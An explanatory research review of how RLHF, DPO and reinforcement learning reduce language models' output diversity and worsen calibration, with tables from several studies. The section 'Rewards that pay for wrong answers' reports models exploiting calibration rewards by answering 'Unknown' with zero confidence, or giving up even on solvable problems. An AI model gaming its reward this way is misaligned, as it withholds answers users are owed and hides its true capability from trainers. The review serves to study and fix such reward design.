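*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but made their outputs less diverse, both for a single prompt and across prompts. Later papers attributed the loss to different stages of training, usually without separating the effects of the training method from those of the data.

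Researchers can trace diversity loss by stage in Olmo 3 because its developers released the training data and a checkpoint from every stage. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to fiction and contested questions. The checkpoints come from one base model and three lines of training. The Think line is trained to reason before answering, and the Instruct line is trained to answer directly. Both go through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

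The table shows changes in average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in the Think line to narrow data. Its 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, whereas the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. However, Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model. Instruct's −38% is therefore a partial recovery from Think's −62%, and the experiment can't separate the effect of broader data from the effect of retraining a model whose diversity had already collapsed. DPO then removed more diversity from the Instruct line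 than from the Think line, which had less left.

Reinforcement learning reduced diversity only slightly on average, but the loss was large on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. There, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, while accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%. GSM8K alone accounts for more than half of the Instruct line's average loss at this stage.

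The RL-Zero result is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of those models didn't learn much. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the final Think model 93%. But one version trained for longer on code improved from 1.6% to 66.5% in single-attempt accuracy on the HumanEval programming test. The embedding distance among all its programs was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411). Among correct programs alone it was lower (0.071 against 0.123), though the base model had few correct programs to compare.

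None of these reinforcement learning stages used a KL penalty, and the study included no comparison run with one. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty may help raise the diversity of finished models, but they can't test this with their data. Comparing RL-Zero with Think doesn't help either, because the two lines differ in their data, starting point and number of stages. DPO includes an implicit KL constraint, but the study didn't vary its strength. The study does show that these models lost most of the missing diversity before reinforcement learning began, so a stability term in that stage could not have affected that loss.

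Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models gave similar answers because they reasoned first. They suppressed the reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Those summaries also got worse, beating the reference summary 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so some of the recovered variety may have been poor writing.

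### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A model can lose variety by dropping wrong answers as well as good ones, as in the prime number example. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all responses and among only the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. The last column below shows the drop among correct responses divided by the drop among all responses, calculated from their figures for the base model and the final Instruct model.

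| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of loss that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following explicit constraints) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
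| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was incorrect code. On the other five tasks, most of the loss was among correct answers. The paper's text gives that share as 38% for MBPP, but this looks like the share due to removed errors. The split is approximate because a prompt counts toward the measure of variety among correct answers only if the model answered it correctly at least twice. The base model's score on that measure therefore comes from a smaller and probably easier set of problems.

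### When reinforcement learning narrows correct answers

Embeddings are an imprecise way to tell whether two correct solutions differ. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, instead use problems where a program can check whether an answer is correct and identify which solution it is. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, including coloring a graph so that connected points have different colors and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits.

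Their main measure is the probability that two correct responses give different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ q(c)²

where q(c) is the share of correct responses that give solution c. In the prime number example, 23 and 29 make up 75% and 25% of the correct answers, so D is 0.375. Removing the wrong answer, 27, leaves D unchanged. The quantity 1/(1 − D) gives an effective number of solutions, here 1.6.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reinforcement learning algorithms on each kind of problem. D fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, which involved writing small Python functions, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as low as 22.

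This is consistent with the small average changes in Olmo 3. ModeBench measures variety on the same kind of problem that the model trained on, over eight passes through 384 examples. The Olmo 3 averages include many tasks that the reward didn't apply to, and the models had already lost most of their diversity. The measures could also give different results because two valid colorings written as short strings of digits may have almost identical embeddings.

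ModeBench also directly tests the KL penalty, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Without a penalty, training left no measurable variety among correct answers to the ingredient problems. With β at 0.3, D was 0.93, about the same as before training, and the model solved 83% of the problems within eight attempts, compared with about 53% in unpenalized runs. On algebra problems, the same β preserved little variety (D was 0.10), and the success rate was only 21%, compared with about 46% without the penalty. Across the tasks where initial diversity was measurable, a stronger penalty generally preserved more variety but somewhat reduced correctness. The penalty works best when the reference model already gives a good range of answers. A β of 0.3 is far above the 0.001 used for *DeepSeek-R1*.

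Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop, in which common answers get larger updates, explains much of this narrowing. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, adds a mechanism that spreads it between prompts. A language model represents each context as a feature vector φ before converting it into token probabilities. When training reinforces token y in context c′, part of the resulting push on token probabilities in another context c is proportional to

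reward × ⟨φ(c), φ(c′)⟩ × (e_y − π(·|c′))

The middle term measures how similar the model's feature vectors are for the two contexts. The last term raises the sampled token and lowers the others, with e_y equal to 1 for token y and 0 elsewhere. In two models of about 3 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between feature vectors was 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction. Tomihari proves that if the similarities are never negative, this part of a rewarded update favors the sampled token over all others in every context. Because the policy samples high-probability tokens most often, the effect usually reinforces them.

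This may be how the answer 0 spread between problems in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. But the proof covers only one of the update's two components. The other component depends on how the features change and can distinguish between contexts better. A negative reward also reverses the push, so the result describes a tendency toward collapse but doesn't show that collapse is inevitable.

### Losing the ability to take another view

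A narrow default would matter less if users could get other answers by asking for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether they can, using questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, each with two opposing sides. For each dimension, the team trained one copy of a model toward each side, then checked which answer each copy gave by default and whether it could follow an instruction to take the other side.

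With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favored side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. Their ability to take the opposing side when instructed declined more gradually. Both effects extended to topics absent from training and also occurred with DPO and RLHF. The models also lost the ability to recognize which answer matched the opposing view, so most failures didn't look like refusals. The decline came later in free-form writing, and some models could still argue for the opposing option after they no longer picked it.

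With DPO and RLHF, models trained under a weaker KL constraint lost more steerability after the same number of training steps. The one-sided training signal caused the loss, and the constraint limited it. Real post-training mixes many goals, so a deployed model could lose much less.

The ability also came back easily. The team took Llama models that had almost completely lost it and trained them only to recognize which answer fitted which view. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% after a small number of updates, while the default answers mostly stayed the same. Some of the recovery may reflect the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts, but its speed suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to elicit without erasing it.

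### Training for variety

If a reward doesn't distinguish among good answers, one remedy is to use a training method that does. d'Aliberti and colleagues use a replay method that stores one example of every correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally, regardless of how often the model found each one. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the better-scoring version of replay raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% relative to training without replay, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. But replay can't preserve a solution that the model never found, and it needs a checker that can distinguish between solutions.

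*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned training, a method for open-ended prompts. The system prompt assigns the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", with no description of the role. The model answers the same prompt in six roles, and each response earns a diversity reward based on its distance from the most similar of the other five. A response earns this reward only if it passes a quality threshold, which depends on how the original model scored on that prompt. The threshold stops the model from earning the reward with nonsense.

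The trained model named 40 different shades of blue when asked 100 times for one, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On held-out open-ended prompts, embedding distance rose by 265%, though training had rewarded a similar measure. Average accuracy on general benchmarks rose by 10.3 points. Training included a KL penalty, so reinforcement learning with such a penalty can increase variety if the reward favors it. Developers can leave out the role when they want one ordinary answer.

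Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose how often each perspective should appear, and penalize departures from that mix. At the optimum, each perspective's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. Slocum and colleagues' formula turned a 60/40 split of opinion into 98/2. With a target of 60/40 and α at 0.5, the result would be about 90/10. So far, the team has tried the method in only two small settings, where it moved the mix of views closer to the target.

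### Who bears the cost

Someone who asks for one story may be better off with the final Olmo 3 models, whose stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons by an AI judge. But the effective number of distinct stories per 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6, which matters when someone asks for ten stories or when many people ask for one each. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced less distinct ideas. An individual user may never notice this, since each idea can be good on its own.

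When a model's default responses suit most users, people with minority views have to add an instruction to get responses that reflect their views, and that instruction may not work if steerability has declined. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its embedding diversity. Its responses still contradicted one another slightly more often than they agreed, which could mean that it still expressed several positions or that it was inconsistent. None of the four measures can show whose views disappeared.

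Methods that draw many samples lose some of their benefit. Majority voting raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points but the final Think model's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. In a fairer comparison, two Olmo 3 models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the model with more varied correct solutions and 7 for the other. Voting counts only final answers, so the variety of correct solutions can't have helped directly. That model's errors may also have been more scattered, and scattered errors are easier to outvote.

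More sampling doesn't necessarily recover the missing answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven leading models, and each averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol colored every graph correctly in one test, but eight attempts produced only 1.16 different colorings on average. On Python problems with hundreds of possible solutions, 512 attempts produced between one and four. The developers haven't published enough detail about their training methods to show which stage caused the low diversity. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model produced alone, because the models tended to give different answers.

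## Does reinforcement learning make models overconfident, and can the reward prevent it?

Rewarding a model only for correct answers leaves it overconfident. On tasks like those used in training, calibration error usually falls, but mostly because accuracy rises toward confidence that was already close to 100%. On unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy often stays flat, the error can grow. This happens even without a KL penalty, so a stability term isn't needed to explain it. Adding a reward term that scores the model's stated confidence against whether its answer is correct greatly reduces the error, though less on unfamiliar tasks, and sometimes lowers accuracy.

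### Why a correctness reward favors certainty

Take the minor composer's birth year again, and suppose the evidence favors 1871 over 1874 by 60% to 40%. Across many such questions, the favored answer is right 60% of the time. A policy that always gives the favored answer earns an average reward of 0.6. A policy that gives each answer in proportion to its chance of being right earns less:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

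Training therefore pushes the policy toward answering 1871 every time. Its token probabilities are then close to 1 for an answer that has a 40% chance of being wrong.

A correctness reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states. If a model answers "1871", it earns the same reward whether it adds "I'm 60% sure" or "I'm 100% sure". The reward neither favors nor corrects exaggeration, so stated confidence depends on the starting model and on side effects of other updates.

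In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof doesn't establish this, because any mix of correct responses earns the same reward, as with the two primes. The optimum is unique in the composer's case because one answer is more likely to be right than the other.

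### Before and after training

Studies of this effect measure confidence in different ways. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) use a number that the model writes after its answer. Ma's team used both a written number and token probabilities. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the single token that names the model's choice, such as "B". *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) does much the same for multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" when the model is asked whether its answer was correct.

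The table shows each model before and after training with a correctness reward. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Study and model | Confidence | Tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Stated | HotpotQA (used in training) | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
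| Same model | Stated | Six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Stated | Mathematics (used in training) | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Same model | Stated | General reasoning | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Stated | Mathematics | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
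| Same model | Token | Mathematics | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Token | CommonsenseQA | 80.5% → 83.8% | 0.168 → 0.148 | not given |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Token | Seven tasks | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell where accuracy clearly rose, and grew where accuracy stalled or fell. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average stated confidence in the first experiment rose from about 93% to 100%, both on HotpotQA and on the other datasets.

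HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and Damani and colleagues deleted one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The model therefore often lacked the evidence to answer, but after training it still almost always reported about 100% confidence. Because the confidence barely varied, its AUROC is 0.50, and it can't help a user decide which answers to check.

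Ma and colleagues found that average confidence on the 2024 AIME competition rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also report a "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Across all their mathematics benchmarks, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. By its published formula, it can't exceed the ECE, yet 0.362 is well above the ECE of 0.248 in the table. The team must have computed it some other way, so the rise is hard to interpret. The drop in AUROC is better evidence of harm because it occurred for both kinds of confidence.

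### All-or-nothing confidence

The result from Xie and colleagues looks like an exception, because ECE fell slightly while the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones barely changed. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which explains most of it. But about a third comes from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where accuracy hardly changed (54.2% to 54.4%) and training instead changed the model's confidence.

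The team sorted the TriviaQA answers by confidence into ten equal groups. Here are four groups from the middle, with accuracy first and average confidence second:

| Group | Starting model | After GRPO | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 34% / 98% | 30% / 0% | 23% / 31% |
| 5th | 45% / 100% | 44% / 1% | 44% / 46% |
| 6th | 59% / 100% | 67% / 96% | 64% / 64% |
| 7th | 74% / 100% | 79% / 100% | 81% / 78% |

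After GRPO, the model gave almost no credence to answers that were right 44% of the time and almost complete credence to answers that were right 67% of the time. The arithmetic from the composer example predicts this. The training data included the question "Is this answer correct?", with a reward of 1 for the right verdict. If an answer has a 44% chance of being right, always saying "No" earns an average of 0.56, while saying "Yes" at random 44% of the time earns 0.51. The best policy is therefore to always say "No" when the chance is below 50% and "Yes" when it is above. This reward can therefore make a model underconfident as well as overconfident.

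Supervised fine-tuning on the same data minimizes cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probability matches how often the answer is right. Across the seven tasks, this fine-tuning lowered ECE to 0.034 and raised AUROC to 0.879. The starting model had already been through GRPO, so the experiment shows that a short extra stage can restore calibration, but it can't show how much the original reinforcement learning harmed calibration.

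All-or-nothing confidence scores are a practical problem for systems that act on them. Xie and colleagues had models look up documents only when confidence fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

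### What the final token measures

Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before training them. The models were already overconfident on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, where they gave their chosen option a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses.

They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option 92% to 100% of the time, and its final token was again almost certain. The final token seems to copy the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

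On this view, doubt would have to show up earlier, for example as different reasoning in different samples. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't improve this kind of calibration, because there are no moderately confident responses to reinforce. Even if there were, a correctness reward wouldn't favor them.

Supervised fine-tuning again did much better, with an ECE of 0.06 on CommonsenseQA for the largest model, against 0.148 for GRPO. But the team trained the supervised models to answer without reasoning first. Some of the advantage may come from leaving out the reasoning, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the training method.

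### The reward or the stability terms?

Damani and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Yaldiz and colleagues all trained without a KL penalty, and Xie and colleagues gave it a weight (β) of only 0.001. The penalty therefore can't have caused the overconfidence in the first three studies and is unlikely to have caused it in the fourth. These runs still used clipping, whose upper limit tends to lower entropy, so the reward wasn't the only influence.

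These studies compare rewards and training methods while holding the stability terms fixed, so they can't show how much more or less overconfident the models would have been at another β. The most direct evidence comes from the experiment by Jin and colleagues, in which an entropy penalty made a model more confident in its wrong answers and an entropy bonus reduced the effect. In the *CARE-RFT* comparison, training without the KL penalty preserved calibration less well.

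The earlier formula for the optimum under a KL penalty also has a consequence for calibration. In the composer's case, 1871 earns 0.6 on average and 1874 earns 0.4. If the reference model splits its answers 60/40, matching the evidence, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of 1871 by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Share of 1871 at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.7% |
| 0.1 | 91.7% |
| 0.04 | 99.6% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% |

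At β = 1 the policy's probabilities would still be roughly calibrated, but at the values developers normally use they would not be.

The penalty also can't add calibration that the reference model lacks. In the experiments above, the starting models already stated more than 90% confidence on average, so penalizing divergence from them would help preserve their overconfidence. A clean test would vary only β or only the entropy coefficient and measure ECE for both token probabilities and stated confidence.

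### Adding confidence to the reward

If the reward ignores stated confidence, the obvious remedy is to include it. Damani and colleagues call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With C equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = C − (q − C)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. For an answer that is right with probability p = 0.6, the rewards are:

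| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, which makes the second term zero. The reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence, the average reward is 0.36 for answering 1871 and 0.16 for answering 1874.

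RLCR doesn't preserve variety, though. A policy that gives each year in proportion to its probability, and states the right confidence for each, would average a reward of only 0.28. The best policy still answers 1871 every time, but it adds that it is 60% sure. Someone who asks only once can now see the doubt that used to show up as disagreement between samples.

When the same starting model was trained on HotpotQA, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the correctness reward. On mathematics, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 and an accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 0.26 and 72.9% for the correctness reward.

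The gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks. On the six other datasets, the HotpotQA model had an ECE of 0.21, which is still large but much better than the 0.46 from the correctness reward or the 0.40 before training. The model's confidence values were also sometimes inconsistent. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidence given to the different answers shouldn't add up to more than 1. The sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar data.

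RLCR changes the prompt as well as the reward, because it asks the model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. Damani and colleagues tested the two parts separately on HotpotQA:

| Training reward | Analysis of uncertainty when tested | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 0.37 |
| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 |

The reward clearly matters more. Asking a model to reflect on its uncertainty does little if training never rewarded an accurate report.

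Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict when its answers are right. Such a classifier came close to RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, and did slightly worse than RLCR on the unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.24. It also requires running two large models.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The balance between correctness and calibration in the reward matters a lot, because the easiest way for a model to be perfectly calibrated is to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state a confidence of zero. RLCR gives this strategy a reward of 0, which is never better than an honest attempt, but other plausible rewards make it the best choice on hard questions.

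Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens and test it in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt at p = 0.6 and the value of p below which a deliberate error earns more. It also gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on easy and hard questions from a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random.

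| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.6 | Error pays better below | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.60 | never | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.36 | never | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 0.12 | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | −0.07 | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| −Brier alone | −0.24 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The log score, a respectable way to grade forecasts, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. On average, an honest forecaster loses exactly the entropy of the outcome, which is 0.673 in the composer's case. That loss is larger than the 0.6 earned for correctness, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up.

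Near the end of training, the model answered some questions with "Unknown" and a confidence of 0. These rewards favored that response on questions the model couldn't answer, where it is appropriate, but also on questions the model had a good chance of getting right.

The collapse can go further than the theory predicts. On a harder mathematics dataset, doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero even on the easy problems, where training with the correctness reward gave 53%. In theory, the change should have discouraged attempts only where the chance of success was below 50%. Giving up may have spread between problems through shared parameters, much as the answer 0 did in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

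Tan and colleagues also show that a reward can be safe from this kind of exploitation and still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned toward whichever error their reward penalized less, and those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy, however. A model trained with one that strongly discouraged overconfidence got 33% of the easy mathematics problems right, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

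A developer can therefore choose which error to discourage more. For a medical assistant, excessive confidence is probably worse than excessive caution.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that improving calibration lowers accuracy when a single reward combines the two goals. Suppose half of a policy's responses are confident, with 95% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, and half are hesitant, with 60% stated confidence and 40% accuracy. The policy is overconfident, since its average confidence is 77.5% and its accuracy is 55%. It can reduce its average confidence by giving more hesitant responses. If 60% of its responses are hesitant, average confidence falls to 74%, but accuracy also falls, to 52%.

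The paper's proof generalizes this. When a policy is overconfident and its confident responses are more often right, the update direction that lowers confidence conflicts with the one that raises accuracy. However, the proof holds accuracy constant when differentiating the calibration loss. Raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, which reduces this conflict.

RLCR's reward shows why the omission matters. At a stated confidence of 0.95, the reward is 0.9975 for a right answer and −0.9025 for a wrong one, so the Brier term nearly doubles the advantage of being right. The proof therefore doesn't explain why RLCR would lose accuracy.

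RLCR was less accurate than GRPO in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.5% with RLCR and 60.4% with GRPO. But the GRPO model's accuracy dropped to 57.4% when it was also asked to state its confidence, so that request may account for most of the difference. The comparison isn't exact, because RLCR had trained with the request and GRPO hadn't. The gap was larger on one set of programming problems, where RLCR scored 26.7% and GRPO scored 32.0%.

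Their method, DCPO, gives the reasoning and the confidence separate rewards and applies each only to its own tokens, so an update to the stated confidence can't directly discourage the reasoning before it. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without the separation. This is better evidence for a conflict than the proof, because it compares versions of the same method.

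DCPO is also biased. It compares stated confidence with the average of the group's success rate and the individual response's correctness. In the composer example, this target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Because the penalty is the absolute difference, the model does best on average by stating the more common target, 0.8, even though the true probability is 0.6. Tan and colleagues note that this kind of reward doesn't necessarily favor calibrated confidence. In practice, DCPO still achieved about the same ECE as RLCR, which scored 0.139.

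Yaldiz and colleagues adjust token probabilities by training the final token separately, toward full certainty when the answer is right and toward an even spread over the options when it is wrong. This resembles an entropy bonus that applies only to mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, it reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. On a related test that the model hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.049 to 0.018 and accuracy rose slightly.

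With two options, this training also sets its targets too high. A choice that is right 60% of the time has an average target of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Some overconfidence remains because the team wanted the chosen option to stay the most likely one. Otherwise, the final answer could contradict the reasoning.

### Too few confidence values to learn from

A good reward can still fail if the model never outputs the right confidence value. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models before reinforcement learning. Fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

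Suppose a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.6 in the other 1%, and 0.6 is correct. In GRPO groups of eight, 92% would contain no response that states 0.6, so those groups could not reinforce it. The team proves that the average update to each value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In this example, the push toward 0.6 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated the two values equally often.

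This matches the results of training Qwen3-8B with RLCR. ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly moved its confidence among a few high values. From an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, the share of problems the model solved dropped by 39.1%, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The proposed solution, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The base model answers each question 50 times. If 30 answers are right, the success rate is 0.6, and CalibSFT averages that rate with each answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer therefore gets a confidence target of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. Across the 50 answers, the targets average 0.6, so they match the success rate while still assigning higher confidence to right answers.

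CalibSFT uses the same number of examples for every target value. Otherwise, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, because the model solves many questions either every time or never. CalibSFT trains the model to state low confidence after wrong answers, but not to imitate the reasoning that led to them.

Starting from CalibSFT improved average calibration for all five of the reward methods they tried. The table shows two of them:

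| Method | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| RLCR after CalibSFT | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

Accuracy also rose slightly. CalibSFT alone, however, lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from the base model's 0.657 to 0.612. Fine-tuning seems to give the model a wide range of confidence values, and reinforcement learning seems to teach it when to use them.

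Wang and colleagues' analysis also suggests some predictions about stability terms, which they didn't test. An entropy penalty on the confidence tokens would narrow the range of values further, and a KL penalty toward the original model would pull the policy back toward the few high values it started with. If the reference model has already been through CalibSFT, the KL penalty would instead help keep the wider range.

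### Overconfidence in released models

Released models are also overconfident, but the cause is much harder to identify. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their finished, instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by measuring the probability of each answer option. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. Using the chat format, which marks the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, raised ECE by another 0.027.

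| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Here ECE rose even though accuracy improved, unlike in most of the experiments above. One reason may be that these base models started out well calibrated, with an average ECE of about 0.06, so their calibration had much more room to worsen than that of a model that was already overconfident.

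Stated confidence was also worse after instruction tuning in most comparisons, and it depended on who appeared to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the same answer as either its own or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 18 percentage points on a percentage scale and 27 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

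The model was better calibrated, without any retraining, when the answer was presented as the user's. But the test included all four options for each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Anything that lowers confidence in every answer would score well on such a test, and the benefit could be smaller for answers the model chose itself.

The comparison can't show which part of training caused the change. Developers may add supervised fine-tuning, preference training and several rounds of reinforcement learning between a base model and its released version, each with new data. A correctness reward and RLHF may both contribute. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct. Such scores would teach overconfidence directly instead of merely failing to correct it. They also cite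 work attributing overconfidence to synthetic training data.

The size of the calibration error also doesn't show which training term caused it. Instruction tuning raised ECE by 0.022 to 0.322 across the six models, but the models also differ in size, data and training recipe. To attribute an increase to a KL penalty or an entropy term, a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in that term's coefficient and compare their calibration.

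## What is lost when a model stops voicing doubt while it reasons?

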